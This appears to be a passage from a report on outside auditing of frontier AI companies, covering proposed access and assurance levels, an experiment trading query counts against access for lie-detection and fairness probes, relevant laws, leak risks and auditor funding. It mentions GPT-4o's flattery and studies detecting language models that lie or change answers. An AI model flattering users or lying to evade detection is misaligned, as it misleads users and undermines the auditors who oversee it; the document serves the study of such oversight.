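A series of checkpoints helps most with attribution. An evaluator can find the point in training at which a behaviour appeared, then look at the data and rewards from that period. If two of these changed at once, it is hard to tell which one caused the behaviour, as it was with GPT-4o's flattery.

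### Proposals for levels of access

Two proposals from January 2026 try to put arrangements like these on a common scale. Charnock and colleagues grade tests for dangerous capabilities by access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. Their first level combines black-box access with minimal information, the second grey-box access with substantial information, and the third white-box access with comprehensive information. They hoped to clarify an EU code of practice that calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

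Brundage and colleagues instead rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower of their four AI Assurance Levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and attention to the company as a whole. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the findings. In January, they judged that existing practice had reached level 1 at best, recommended level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies, and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

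Deep access doesn't guarantee a high assurance level. An auditor could examine every weight of one model and still not know whether the company ignores its own safety rules. METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to assurance level 2, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's agreements give auditors deep access in some areas, but each covers too little of the company to support a conclusion about the whole.

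Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the proposal, and all three organisations could gain from a rule requiring AI companies to have outside audits. Their interest doesn't make the levels a bad idea, but someone else should probably decide which level an audit has reached.

### Exchanging access for data and computing

Both scales focus on what the company lets auditors access. Goyal and colleagues argue that data and computing power matter too, and that an auditor who can't get more access might sometimes do as well with more queries or computing power. They propose a way to measure when this substitution works.

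A researcher starts by choosing what the audit should detect and how to score it. A small neural network, called a probe, plays the auditor. It receives a level of access $\ell$, ranging from outputs alone to all the hidden layers, and the results of $n$ queries. Its size $p$ stands for the auditor's computing power. The researcher trains and tests probes with every combination of these resources, tries several designs $h$, and keeps the best score $m$:

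$$P(\ell,n,p)=\max_h\, m(h;\ell,n,p)$$

A level curve connects the combinations of query count and access level that give the same score. If 3,000 queries without access to hidden layers gave the same score as 100 queries with access to one, the auditor could accept either. If the score were the same at every level of access, the auditor would have no reason to argue with the company about access for that audit.

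The results differed sharply between the three simulated audits. Extra queries helped more than deeper access in measuring the gap between two groups' average outcomes. More computing power also helped there, as a larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. An auditor checking that kind of fairness can reasonably trade access to the model's internals for more data.

When a dishonest developer substituted the answer to a different input, a probe given only yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess. With deeper access, extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, but extra computing rarely helped.

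In lie detection for language models, more transcripts partly made up for a lack of access to hidden layers. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the probe's AUROC by about 0.17 without hidden layers, but by only 0.06 with them. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company worried about its secrets could therefore share only that layer and still give the auditor almost all the benefit, at least for the type of lie the probe was trained to detect.

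The best trade-off also depended on the model. With only the text of the replies, the probe reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A regulator who tested only Gemma before setting a standard might conclude that auditors hardly need internal access.

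More access could make lie detection worse when the type of lie was new. One test used models that changed an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. Probes trained on models that had been told to lie scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. They did slightly worse with hidden layers than with word probabilities alone. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. More transcripts also lowered scores on new types of lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average.

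The level curves probably overstate somewhat how well a real auditor would do, because each point is the best of 64 runs on the test data, and an auditor couldn't pick out the best run. The probes also learned from examples with known answers, in one case from more than a thousand other models, which few auditors would have. But a cleverer method might do better with the same resources.

The experiment varied only what the auditor could see of the model's computation. Much of the access METR and Apollo have gained is to training data, internal documents and staff, and nobody has measured how many queries these could replace. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending the framework to cover such resources. Even without those measurements, their case for specifying access, data and computing together is convincing, because a right to inspect a model is of little use to an auditor who lacks the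 computing power to run it.

### Laws, bills and voluntary promises

METR and the others get access under contracts, but in the EU the European Commission also has a legal power to demand it. Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the documents it has requested aren't enough to show that the provider is complying with the law, or to investigate large-scale risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. The Act's original timetable brought this power into effect in August 2026. A journalist or a nonprofit can't use it unless the Commission appoints them.

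New York City's hiring law requires an audit but doesn't entitle the auditor to see inside the software. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition covers only death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face therefore didn't trigger the duty to report. In any case, a report to the state would be much less than an outside audit.

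The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits of frontier AI companies, but it doesn't yet give anyone a right of access. In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

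### Leaks

Each additional evaluator with inside access could leak secrets or have them stolen. The weights are the most valuable target, because a thief who copies them has the model and can train away its safeguards. Even API access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite work in which outsiders used ordinary queries to extract training text and train cheaper imitations of the model.

One way to protect sensitive information is to have evaluators work at the company. METR's team uses Anthropic's offices and hardware, so sensitive files don't have to leave the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps information at the strictest level from most of its own staff. This makes leaks less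 likely but leaves fewer colleagues who can check the work.

A restricted research interface, like the one Casper and colleagues describe, keeps the weights on the company's servers. To look for signs of deception, for example, an auditor could submit a set of prompts and the code for a linear probe. The server would run the model, apply the probe to its activations and return one score per prompt. The company could log each request and limit how much data leaves the server, so nobody could reconstruct the weights from the results. The auditor would still need proof that the server had run the right model.

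Brundage and colleagues also mention using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This keeps the material confidential, but the auditor has to trust the summary, which can omit details the auditor would have noticed in the original.

### Who pays, and who has time to read it all

Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture fits this standard poorly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

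METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying on donations and refusing payment for its evaluations. But Scripps News reports that AI companies give it free access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR also can't assess the next unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. An evaluator in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

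Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and AI companies to accept standard terms so that they can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

Auditors still have limited time to use this access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier AI company, and that reading everything an employee can see would take up most of their time (quoted in Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). His firm does security consulting, so he may have an interest in larger audits, but the difficulty is real. METR's chief executive said in an interview that it has also struggled to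 hire enough researchers (cited in Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*).

The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack took 18 person-days. Apollo's six people will have about 500 person-days if they work full time. Even so, if six evaluators each read 100 randomly sampled transcripts a day for 60 days and found no failures in all 36,000, the upper bound from the $3/N$ formula would still be one failure per 12,000 transcripts. A language model could read far more transcripts, but the evaluators would then have to measure how many failures it misses.
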